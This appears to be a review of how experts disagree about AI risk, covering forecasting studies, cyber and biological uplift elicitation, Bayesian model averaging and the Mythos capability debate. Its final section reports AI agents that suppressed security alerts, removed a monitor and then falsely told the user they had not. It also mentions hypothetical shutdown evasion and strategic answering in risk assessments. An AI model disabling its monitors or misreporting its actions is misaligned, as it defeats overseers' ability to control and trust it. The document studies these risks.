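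| First bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. But groups that give similar total probabilities of harm can still expect it to come about in different ways. The concerned group put a 12% chance on AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, against 0.02% for the sceptics. The sceptics put a 4% chance on people using AI to make life miserable, against 2% for the concerned group. Developers would need different safeguards to prevent each of these harms.

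The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warning signs.

The two groups also had a more basic disagreement about what needs explaining. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

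One concerned participant said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of going well. If all five must go badly to cause extinction, its probability is about 3%. If all five must go well to avoid extinction, its probability is about 97%. In a fault tree, the sceptic would join the failures with an AND gate and the concerned person would use an OR gate. Averaging their probabilities for each step would not resolve the disagreement, because they already agree on all five.

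### Conditional trees

A *conditional tree* breaks a long-range forecast into a branching series of earlier events. The analyst picks events that might happen before the harm, then asks each side how likely each event is and how likely the harm would be with and without it. The analyst ranks the events by how much each side would expect to learn from finding out whether they happened, and can then repeat the process within each branch.

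In the invented example, if AI agents evade shutdown in tests by 2030, the next question is whether a developer loses control of an agent in real use by 2050.

| After agents evade shutdown in tests | Concerned team | Sceptical team |
|---|---|---|
| Developer loses control by 2050 | 60% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if so | 40% | 40% |
| Catastrophe if not | 12.5% | 3.1% |

The teams began with estimates that differed by a factor of 20, but they agree in the branch where both events happen. Much of their remaining disagreement in this part of the tree is about whether developers would lose control, which is a better research subject than catastrophe in general.

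*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find questions whose answers would inform estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The researchers interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters, and asked which plausible events would greatly change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then assessed these and, for comparison, ten popular AI questions from public forecasting sites.

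Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, removed an average of 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The comparison favours the interview questions somewhat, because forecasting sites choose questions that are interesting in themselves rather than as indicators of extinction. It still shows that asking people what would change their minds finds more informative questions than relying on what the public is already forecasting.

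Both the experts and the superforecasters valued questions about concrete harms, but the experts were more interested in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. In August 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a public series, *Conditional Trees*, with four of the most informative questions.

### From comparing forecasts to merging causal models

These methods show where people disagree, but the answers cannot be used directly in a causal model. When participants estimated the risk of catastrophe given some event, most of them considered everything they could infer about the world from the event. For example, someone might think AI regulation reduces risk but still become more worried if governments passed it, because governments would probably be responding to alarming developments. To merge causal models, an analyst instead needs each person's estimate of how deliberately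 causing the event would change the risk.

Two conditional forecasts can also differ for several reasons. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI-risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. In the adversarial collaboration, a participant who expected AI to be dangerous might have imagined "an AI resists being shut down" as a machine defying a government, while a sceptic imagined a technicality in a laboratory. They could have given different answers without disagreeing about either case. To separate structural from parameter disagreements, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests having one person adopt another's breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities. If the two then reach similar answers, the structure was probably the main source of disagreement.

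Such comparisons are still worth making before merging models. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' final medians is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. From either figure alone, an analyst could not tell that the groups expect different harms in different centuries, or that some members of the same group interpret the same event in opposite ways. An analyst who knew this would keep the models separate, build one for each person, and not label them by camp.

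The influence of trusted peers also makes it risky to count opinions as independent. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for concerned participants it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of view by people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it means one mistake by a few respected researchers could mislead many members of a group at once.

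The samples cannot show how common any of these views are. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, found many of the concerned ones through a funder's network, and left out everyone in between. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts or researchers in the field, so it is impossible to tell whether their differences come from forecasting skill, training or prior opinions about AI. McCaslin and colleagues report the same problem. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the institute's journal version of the collaboration, is based on the same experiment.

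Individual scores are also unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample at random and found that the order of many questions was mostly chance. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which turned the event from a reason for more worry into a reason for less. Concerned participants also said that new policies would barely change their estimates, but several lowered their estimates when policymakers began to pay attention. Most of the crux questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can check whether participants change their minds as they predicted.

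## Quantitative AI risk models built from expert estimates

Since 2025, several groups have set out the steps by which an AI system could cause harm and asked experts to estimate a number for each one. These models support claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a company or regulator can compare with a limit. Analysts usually fix the steps before asking for numbers, so the models record disagreements about numbers much better than disagreements about causes.

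### From a scenario to an estimate in six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, describe the procedure in the most detail. They intend it for several kinds of AI risk but have mainly applied it to cyberattacks. They want to estimate *uplift*, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task.

1. *Choose scenarios.* The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their example lists give 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set by dropping implausible ones and favouring attacks that are common or that AI is likely to change.
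2. *Break each scenario into factors.* These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying them gives the expected annual damage.
3. *Estimate the baseline.* The analysts use past incidents to estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. A specialist then reviews the figures.
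4. *Choose indicators.* For each factor, the analysts pick a benchmark whose tasks resemble the work involved, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. *Ask experts about uplift.* Using the IDEA protocol, experts estimate each factor again on the assumption that a certain task is the hardest one the attackers' AI can reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. *Combine the estimates.* The analysts turn each expert's figures into probability distributions and run a simulation.

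The analysts fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the expert's best guess and range for each probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*. If the most likely value is *m*, the mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual damage in which every expert has equal weight.

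It matters that each draw uses only one expert. Suppose two experts give these invented figures:

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expert 2 | 300 | 20 | 30% | $2 million | $3.6 billion |
| Average | 200 | 15 | 20% | $1.5 million | $1.85 billion |

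Multiplying the average factors would give $900 million. The simulation gives $1.85 billion because it averages the experts' results rather than their separate steps, which is safer when one expert is more pessimistic at every step. Averaging the results also means that Expert 2 accounts for 97% of the mean, so a user should look at the whole distribution.

### What the structure settles in advance

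Experts in this procedure can disagree about any number in the model, but the simulation can't represent a different set of steps. For example, if an attacker has two methods of completing a step and each works 30% of the time, the step succeeds 51% of the time when the attacker can try both independently, but only 30% of the time when trying one rules out the other. Murray and colleagues have a separate gate for each case, and the analysts choose between them before the experts give their estimates. An expert who thinks the analysts chose the wrong gate can say so in the discussion, but can't record that disagreement in any of the estimates.

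The models also assign no probability to routes that nobody listed. Analysts who use Bayesian networks often add a "leak" term for such routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

The specialist's review is the main safeguard against a bad structure. Murray and colleagues tested it once. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities given to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and covered only wrong numbers. Missing steps are probably harder to spot, since even experienced mechanics barely noticed when Fischhoff and colleagues removed whole branches from a fault tree.

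Finer steps make disagreements easier to locate, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time reduces this problem, provided the expert had the same attack in mind throughout.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

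*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose and refine the scenarios, and one expert reviewed each baseline model.

Human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario's model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to provide up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To save effort, the researchers skipped any factor whose baseline probability was 85% or more.

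The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no such limit. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert estimated a third as many attackers with AI as in the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability.

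The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that the width of an expert's range is often a poor guide to how unusual that expert's view is. A low correlation does not show that the expert was wrong, since the whole group might be far from the truth.

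For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human panel with a language model playing several experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the best AI systems of October 2025 was higher than the baseline, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The increase was not consistently larger for more skilled or less skilled attackers, and no single factor explained most of it across the scenarios. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, the two benchmarks used. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so these higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

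In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against a large company, AI appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools of the time to hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the apparent reduction came from the shape of their ranges. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ones. For example, a baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15 has a PERT mean of 4. If a simulated expert lowers only the highest value, to 3, the mean falls to 2, which halves the estimated risk.

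Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could point to the ones they dispute, which is a good reason to publish a model even when its total is unreliable.

### Two groups with two explanations

An earlier pilot shows more clearly why estimates can differ. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. They told experts that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI. The experts then estimated its chances with an AI system that could solve progressively harder Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

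The experts put the probability of success at 30–35% with the AI systems then available and at 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. The sample was very small. Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, seven answered every question, and the researchers removed data from two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve complex problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that benchmark tasks are neat and isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to use AI effectively.

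The individual estimates for the fourth of the five tasks show what the discussion did:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups. An analyst who convened only Group B would have seen two people agree exactly and had no sign that other specialists would give almost twice their figure. The five estimates are better understood as reflecting two explanations than as five independent opinions.

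The groups also disagree partly about the model's structure. Group B had in mind two extra variables between an AI's benchmark score and an attacker's success: whether the AI can handle connected problems, and whether the attacker can use it well. The pilot's model contained neither, so the disagreement appeared only as a wide range for one probability. Averaging the two groups' estimates would give about 46% and hide why they differ. More benchmark tasks of the same kind would not resolve this. Murray and colleagues propose measuring the step from benchmark score to attacker success more directly, for example with uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

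Some of the spread came from ambiguous wording. Participants asked how well defended the target was, how long the attackers had, and whether an AI "can solve" a task if it succeeds only once. In the researchers' later procedure, an AI can solve a task only if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

### Simulated experts

Specialists who understand both AI and cyberattacks are scarce, and one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. The cyber study therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked its estimates for implausible values.

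For the ransomware scenario, the researchers compared these simulated experts with the nine human ones. The two sets of probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimate. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

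The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This agreement deserves little weight because one language model produced all five sets of estimates, so any error in the model could appear in every set. In an earlier comparison with two groups of human experts, the simulated estimates closely followed those of only one group, and Murray and colleagues describe the simulated estimates as resembling those of the more conservative humans. If specialists are divided as they were in the pilot, replacing them with a language model could remove one side of the disagreement and make the range of estimates misleadingly narrow.

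The researchers found that the estimates were consistent in some ways, though consistent estimates can all be wrong. When they gave the language model scores from two benchmarks that tested similar abilities, its uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Yet it sometimes estimated less uplift for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking did.

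Jackson and colleagues also object that the language model supplying the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If such systems have a blind spot about what they can do, it may affect both the danger and the estimate of it. More capable systems might also recognise that they are part of a risk assessment and answer strategically. The workshop participants still wanted to explore the method, since human experts are few and expensive. A sensible compromise is to use simulated experts to find out which factors matter most, and then ask people about those factors.

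### Parameters that rise and fall together

The number of possible correlations in a model grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters make 10 pairs and ten parameters make 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the parameters as independent, which they say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

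Ignoring correlations between errors in the parameter estimates can make the expected harm far too low. Suppose a model multiplies its parameters together, and an expert thinks each is equally likely to be half its best estimate or one and a half times that estimate. If the errors are independent, the expected harm equals the product of the best estimates. If the errors all go in the same direction, the expected harm is 2.6 times as high with four parameters and 29 times as high with ten. Real correlations will be weaker than in this extreme case, but models with more parameters can still underestimate the harm by more.

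The cyber models deal with part of the problem. Experts estimate every step for a stated level of AI capability, and each draw of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, which preserves any general optimism or pessimism that expert has. But the simulation does not account for the possibility that an expert is wrong about several factors in the same direction. Murray and colleagues give the example of the number of attackers and their chance of success, which the models do not link, although more people would probably attempt an attack that had become easier.

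One remedy is to add a shared cause to the model. If attackers' skill affects all ten parameters, the analyst can draw ten arrows from it instead of estimating 45 pairwise correlations. Jackson and colleagues warn that such additions need estimates too, and that these may be too uncertain for the additions to help. They see this as a strong practical argument for keeping models small.

### A network for deciding when a limit is crossed

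Many AI companies promise to act when a system gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, without saying how much that is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes replacing such phrases with a probability calculated from a Bayesian network, which can include defences and the wider threat as well as the AI's abilities. Analysts would update the network as evidence arrived.

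The cyber models also use Bayesian networks, but only to work out whether a whole attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cannot be used to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another has succeeded. The threshold network is meant to handle such questions, but it requires many more conditional probabilities.

Both designs settle the structure first. The threshold paper treats choosing the variables and arrows as a separate stage from filling in the numbers, and suggests using data and expert opinion for each. The designs differ more in how they handle the numbers:

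| Disagreement about | Cyber risk models | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables to include | Settled beforehand by the analysts and their reviewers | Settled beforehand from data and expert opinion |
| How the variables connect | Settled beforehand, with a success at every listed step necessary for the attack | Settled beforehand, but with room for more kinds of connection |
| The numbers | Kept separate for each expert until the end, with equal weights | Combined for each variable, with more weight for confident experts |

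Combining the numbers variable by variable in effect averages each step, so it can hide the fact that one expert is more pessimistic about everything. The confidence weights can also let an overconfident expert outweigh the data. The paper treats an expert's estimate as if it came from an imaginary set of observations, whose size depends on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of some attack at 20%, and a test then finds 6 successes in 10 attempts. If the expert's estimate counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is (2 + 6)/20, or 40%. If it counts as 90, the combined estimate is (18 + 6)/100, or 24%. Analysts can avoid this problem by basing the size of the imaginary set on the expert's past record.

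The paper does not settle whether one large network or several small ones would work better, but it predicts small and medium-sized ones in the near term. If each network covers a different limit, analysts will have to check that the networks use the same assumptions about attackers and defences.

### Ranking 24 risks without a causal model

Experts can also rate AI risks directly, without a causal model. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

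Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The researchers defined the levels for ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial losses, privacy and democratic norms. A harm was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

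Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When experts instead assumed that organisations and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

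The order of the five risks rated most severe means little, because their average scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 27% included the most common choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

Agreement was easier to find on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Some of the difference may arise because "extremely vulnerable" is the end of the scale, so experts who disagree about how extreme a vulnerability is must all choose it. For severity, the researchers set no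 consensus test and reported the averages of the experts' distributions. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe.

These averages cannot serve as a merged causal account. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm and concentrated on different areas of harm, so readers can't tell whether the 21.5% refers mainly to mass deaths or to large financial losses. Some of the 24 risks also cause others. The list includes competition between developers and the dangerous capabilities that competition might lead them to release too early, so a single catastrophe could count towards both.

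For the same reason, nobody can calculate the overall chance of catastrophe from the list alone. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. The overall chance is 10% if they would all do so in the same circumstances, but about 85% if they are independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn against inferring one. The ranking can help a government decide which risks to study first, but choosing a remedy requires knowing which risks share a cause.

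### Keeping several models side by side

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that the field should expect several risk models and not try to unify them. One reason is that a model for enforcing a limit has to be accurate near that limit, while a model for comparing remedies has to get the causal pathways right. The other reason is that nobody knows enough to pick a single best structure. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend an ensemble of models with somewhat different assumptions, whose outputs analysts compare or average.

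On this view, a gap between two models' results is useful because it can show which assumptions affect the results most, but only if analysts can trace the gap to its source. If the models differ in their variables, data and definitions, any of these could cause the gap, so analysts would have to change one element at a time, for example by running one model's structure with the other's numbers. In the invented case of the agent that altered outside records, adding the monitor to Team C's model would explain the whole difference between its probability of harm and Team B's.

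Jackson and colleagues also argue that agreement on the ranking of remedies may matter more than agreement on total damage. Suppose one model puts annual damage at $10 million and another at $1 billion. In the first model, better monitoring prevents 50% of the damage and staff training prevents 20%. In the second, the figures are 40% and 10%. Monitoring prevents more damage than training in both models, so a company that can afford only one remedy can choose monitoring without settling the hundredfold disagreement.

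But the company may still need the totals to decide whether to buy anything. Monitoring would save $5 million a year in the lower model and $400 million in the higher one. If it cost $50 million a year, it would be worth buying only under the higher model. A regulator enforcing a damage limit would also need the totals.

Rankings can also agree because every model leaves out the same thing. The nine cyber models describe in detail how attackers might use AI but not how defenders might use it in response. They can help identify which steps of an attack deserve attention, but their agreement would be little evidence of whether AI-based defence is worth more than other measures. Agreement can also be limited to the top of a ranking. In industry, the ammonia teams agreed on the most frequent accident but much less on the order of the others.

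### Can Bayesian model averaging supply the weights?

To average an ensemble, analysts need weights for the models. Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging, which researchers use in climate science, weather forecasting and the study of infectious diseases. Each model starts with a prior weight, and analysts multiply it by the probability that the model had given to the data they then observed. They rescale the weights to add up to 1 and take the weighted mean of the models' predictions:

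- Weight of model *k* after the data = prior weight of model *k* × P(data given model *k*), divided by the sum of these products over all the models
- Pooled probability of harm = the sum over the models of (weight of model *k* × P(harm given model *k* and the data))

The method updates the models' weights quickly when outcomes are frequent. Suppose one weather model gives a 30% chance of rain every day and another gives 60%, and it rains on 60 of the next 100 days. If the models started with equal weights, the second ends up with more than 100 million times the weight of the first.

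Years without a catastrophe provide far less evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 2%, again with equal weights. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the first model and 82% under the second. After ten such years, the second model's weight falls only from 50% to 45%, and the pooled annual probability from 1.05% to 0.96%. A catastrophe in the first year would raise the second model's weight to 95%, but too late for the models to help prevent it.

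For catastrophic harm, the weights therefore stay close to those the analysts chose at the start. The result is an ordinary weighted average based on judgement, and its technical name shouldn't give anyone more confidence in it. The method also assumes that one of the models is right. If they all omit the same pathway, no choice of weights will add it.

Data on less severe harm could help, at least for cyberattacks, but they have serious gaps. Jackson and colleagues note that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that attack records often don't show whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, attacks without it will also become harder to find for comparison.

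Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimates with the results of uplift studies. These results could inform the weights given to different models only where the models' predictions differ. If two models both predict that AI will raise novices' success rate at some task from 10% to 30%, a trial that confirms this leaves their relative weights unchanged, even if one predicts 20 times as much damage as the other. To adjust the weights, researchers would have to test a later step where their predictions differ, such as how often defenders contain an attack.

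## AI cases examined by more than one team

Teams rarely publish a formal causal model of the harm an AI system could do, but their reports often contain a causal explanation that someone else disputes. Four cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough published evidence to compare the explanations. The cases concern biological misuse, one model's hacking ability, agents that went beyond their instructions, and tests that several organisations ran together.

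### Biological misuse: information or practical skill

Researchers disagree about what chiefly prevents untrained people from making biological weapons. Some think such people lack information, so an AI system that answers expert questions removes the main obstacle. Others think they lack practical laboratory skill, which people mostly learn by doing the work or watching someone else do it. Testing an AI system's knowledge is a good way to measure how much the system would help them if the main obstacle is information, but it overstates the help if the obstacle is laboratory skill.

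The early studies with human participants tested only the first step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 studies by Mouton, Lucas and Guest and by Patwardhan and colleagues as tests of written planning and finding information. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. But the models of the time were much weaker than today's, and a written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out.

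*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a later study of the same step, found a large benefit. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% when they could also use language models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

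In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. A separate survey had asked subject experts and superforecasters to predict the outcome.

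| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on computer-based problems | about 5% | over 17% |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (actual) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-growing task (actual) | 55% | 69% |

The forecasters predicted a success rate for the group with AI that was about five times the actual one. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI affects the chance of completing them. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the actual ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

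Some details of the laboratory trial complicate the view that skill is the obstacle, although the gap between the trial and the computer study seems to support it. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practical skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, so participants lacked correct information as well as skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People can evidently pass on some practical skill as information by demonstrating it.

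The two views are compatible if success requires both working out the right procedure and carrying it out. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of doing the first and then a 10% chance of doing the second, which gives a 4% chance of success. An AI system that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the chance of success to 8%. A test of knowledge would show a large effect, but a trial with 150 people would probably be too small to detect the increase in success. The results by stage are consistent with this explanation, since the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, even though it did not finish more often.

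Hong and colleagues do not build such a joint model, but they say two explanations for the gap could both be true: benchmarks may overstate how useful AI is to novices, and their participants may have been bad at getting good answers from it. They also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial's models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

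### Claude Mythos Preview: finding flaws or exploiting them

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in its ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic reported that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

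Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately. On exploiting flaws, Epoch AI agreed with the developer. It merged about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

The existing benchmarks for finding flaws had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model. The causal graph has two arrows into the number of flaws found, one from the model's ability and one from spending on the search, and both causes changed in the same month.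 If the organisations had searched 3.6 times as hard with an older model, the May figure might have been the same.

Other evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds flaws is mixed. Mozilla, one of the organisations with access, rated it on a par with elite security researchers. But it found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. The result could also mean that curl had few flaws left, in which case a strong model and a mediocre one would both find little. Running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget would be a much better test.

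Contrary to Epoch AI's distinction, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes significant advances in both skills, citing Anthropic's internal assessments and independent evaluations. The spending problem applies to that conclusion too, at least where it relies on the number of flaws found.

People in the public argument were partly talking about different models. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one that it released in April. Epoch AI found that some people who rated Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early version. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports third-party tests that put GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model from GPT-5.5, level with Mythos. These claims seem to conflict, but they concern different systems. The ammonia teams similarly disagreed about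 a pipe because they had assumed different lengths for it. Axios also reports that early users' results depended on how well people directed the model, a variable that neither Anthropic's claim nor Epoch AI's index includes.

Epoch AI combined test results rather than causal models, and its sources overlap with those of the teams it was checking. Its index includes results from Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's large jump is Anthropic's own. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving fast. That finding is not a separate confirmation of the index, because the index already contains the institute's results.

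The remaining disagreement has a limited effect on hazard analysis. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so a large gain in exploiting flaws raises the chance of a successful attack even if the ability to find them has not changed. It also makes faster repairs more valuable, because attackers can use a known flaw sooner. Anthropic and Epoch AI therefore both have reason to recommend faster repairs, whichever is right about finding flaws.

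### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its AI agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems that monitored them. One suppressed alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitor and then told the user it had not. Several news organisations covered the cases, but all relied on OpenAI's report, so their accounts amount to one source.

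OpenAI offered several explanations without choosing between them:

- *Over-persistence*: the agent pressed on with its task and treated the monitor as one more obstacle. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this possibility "benign".
- *Instructions read as permission*: both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary instructions as leave to weaken them. For example, one agent had orders not to send messages and applied them to security alerts.
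- *A tendency to evade monitoring*: The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI was testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify doing so.

Some of these explanations are compatible. The second describes how the agents reasoned, and either of the others could have caused that reasoning. An agent might read its instructions too generously because it is under pressure to finish or because it tends to evade monitoring. The structural disagreement is therefore about which variable, if any, causes the misreading. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) presents a choice between overzealous instruction-following and evasion, which treats persistence and misreading as a single cause.

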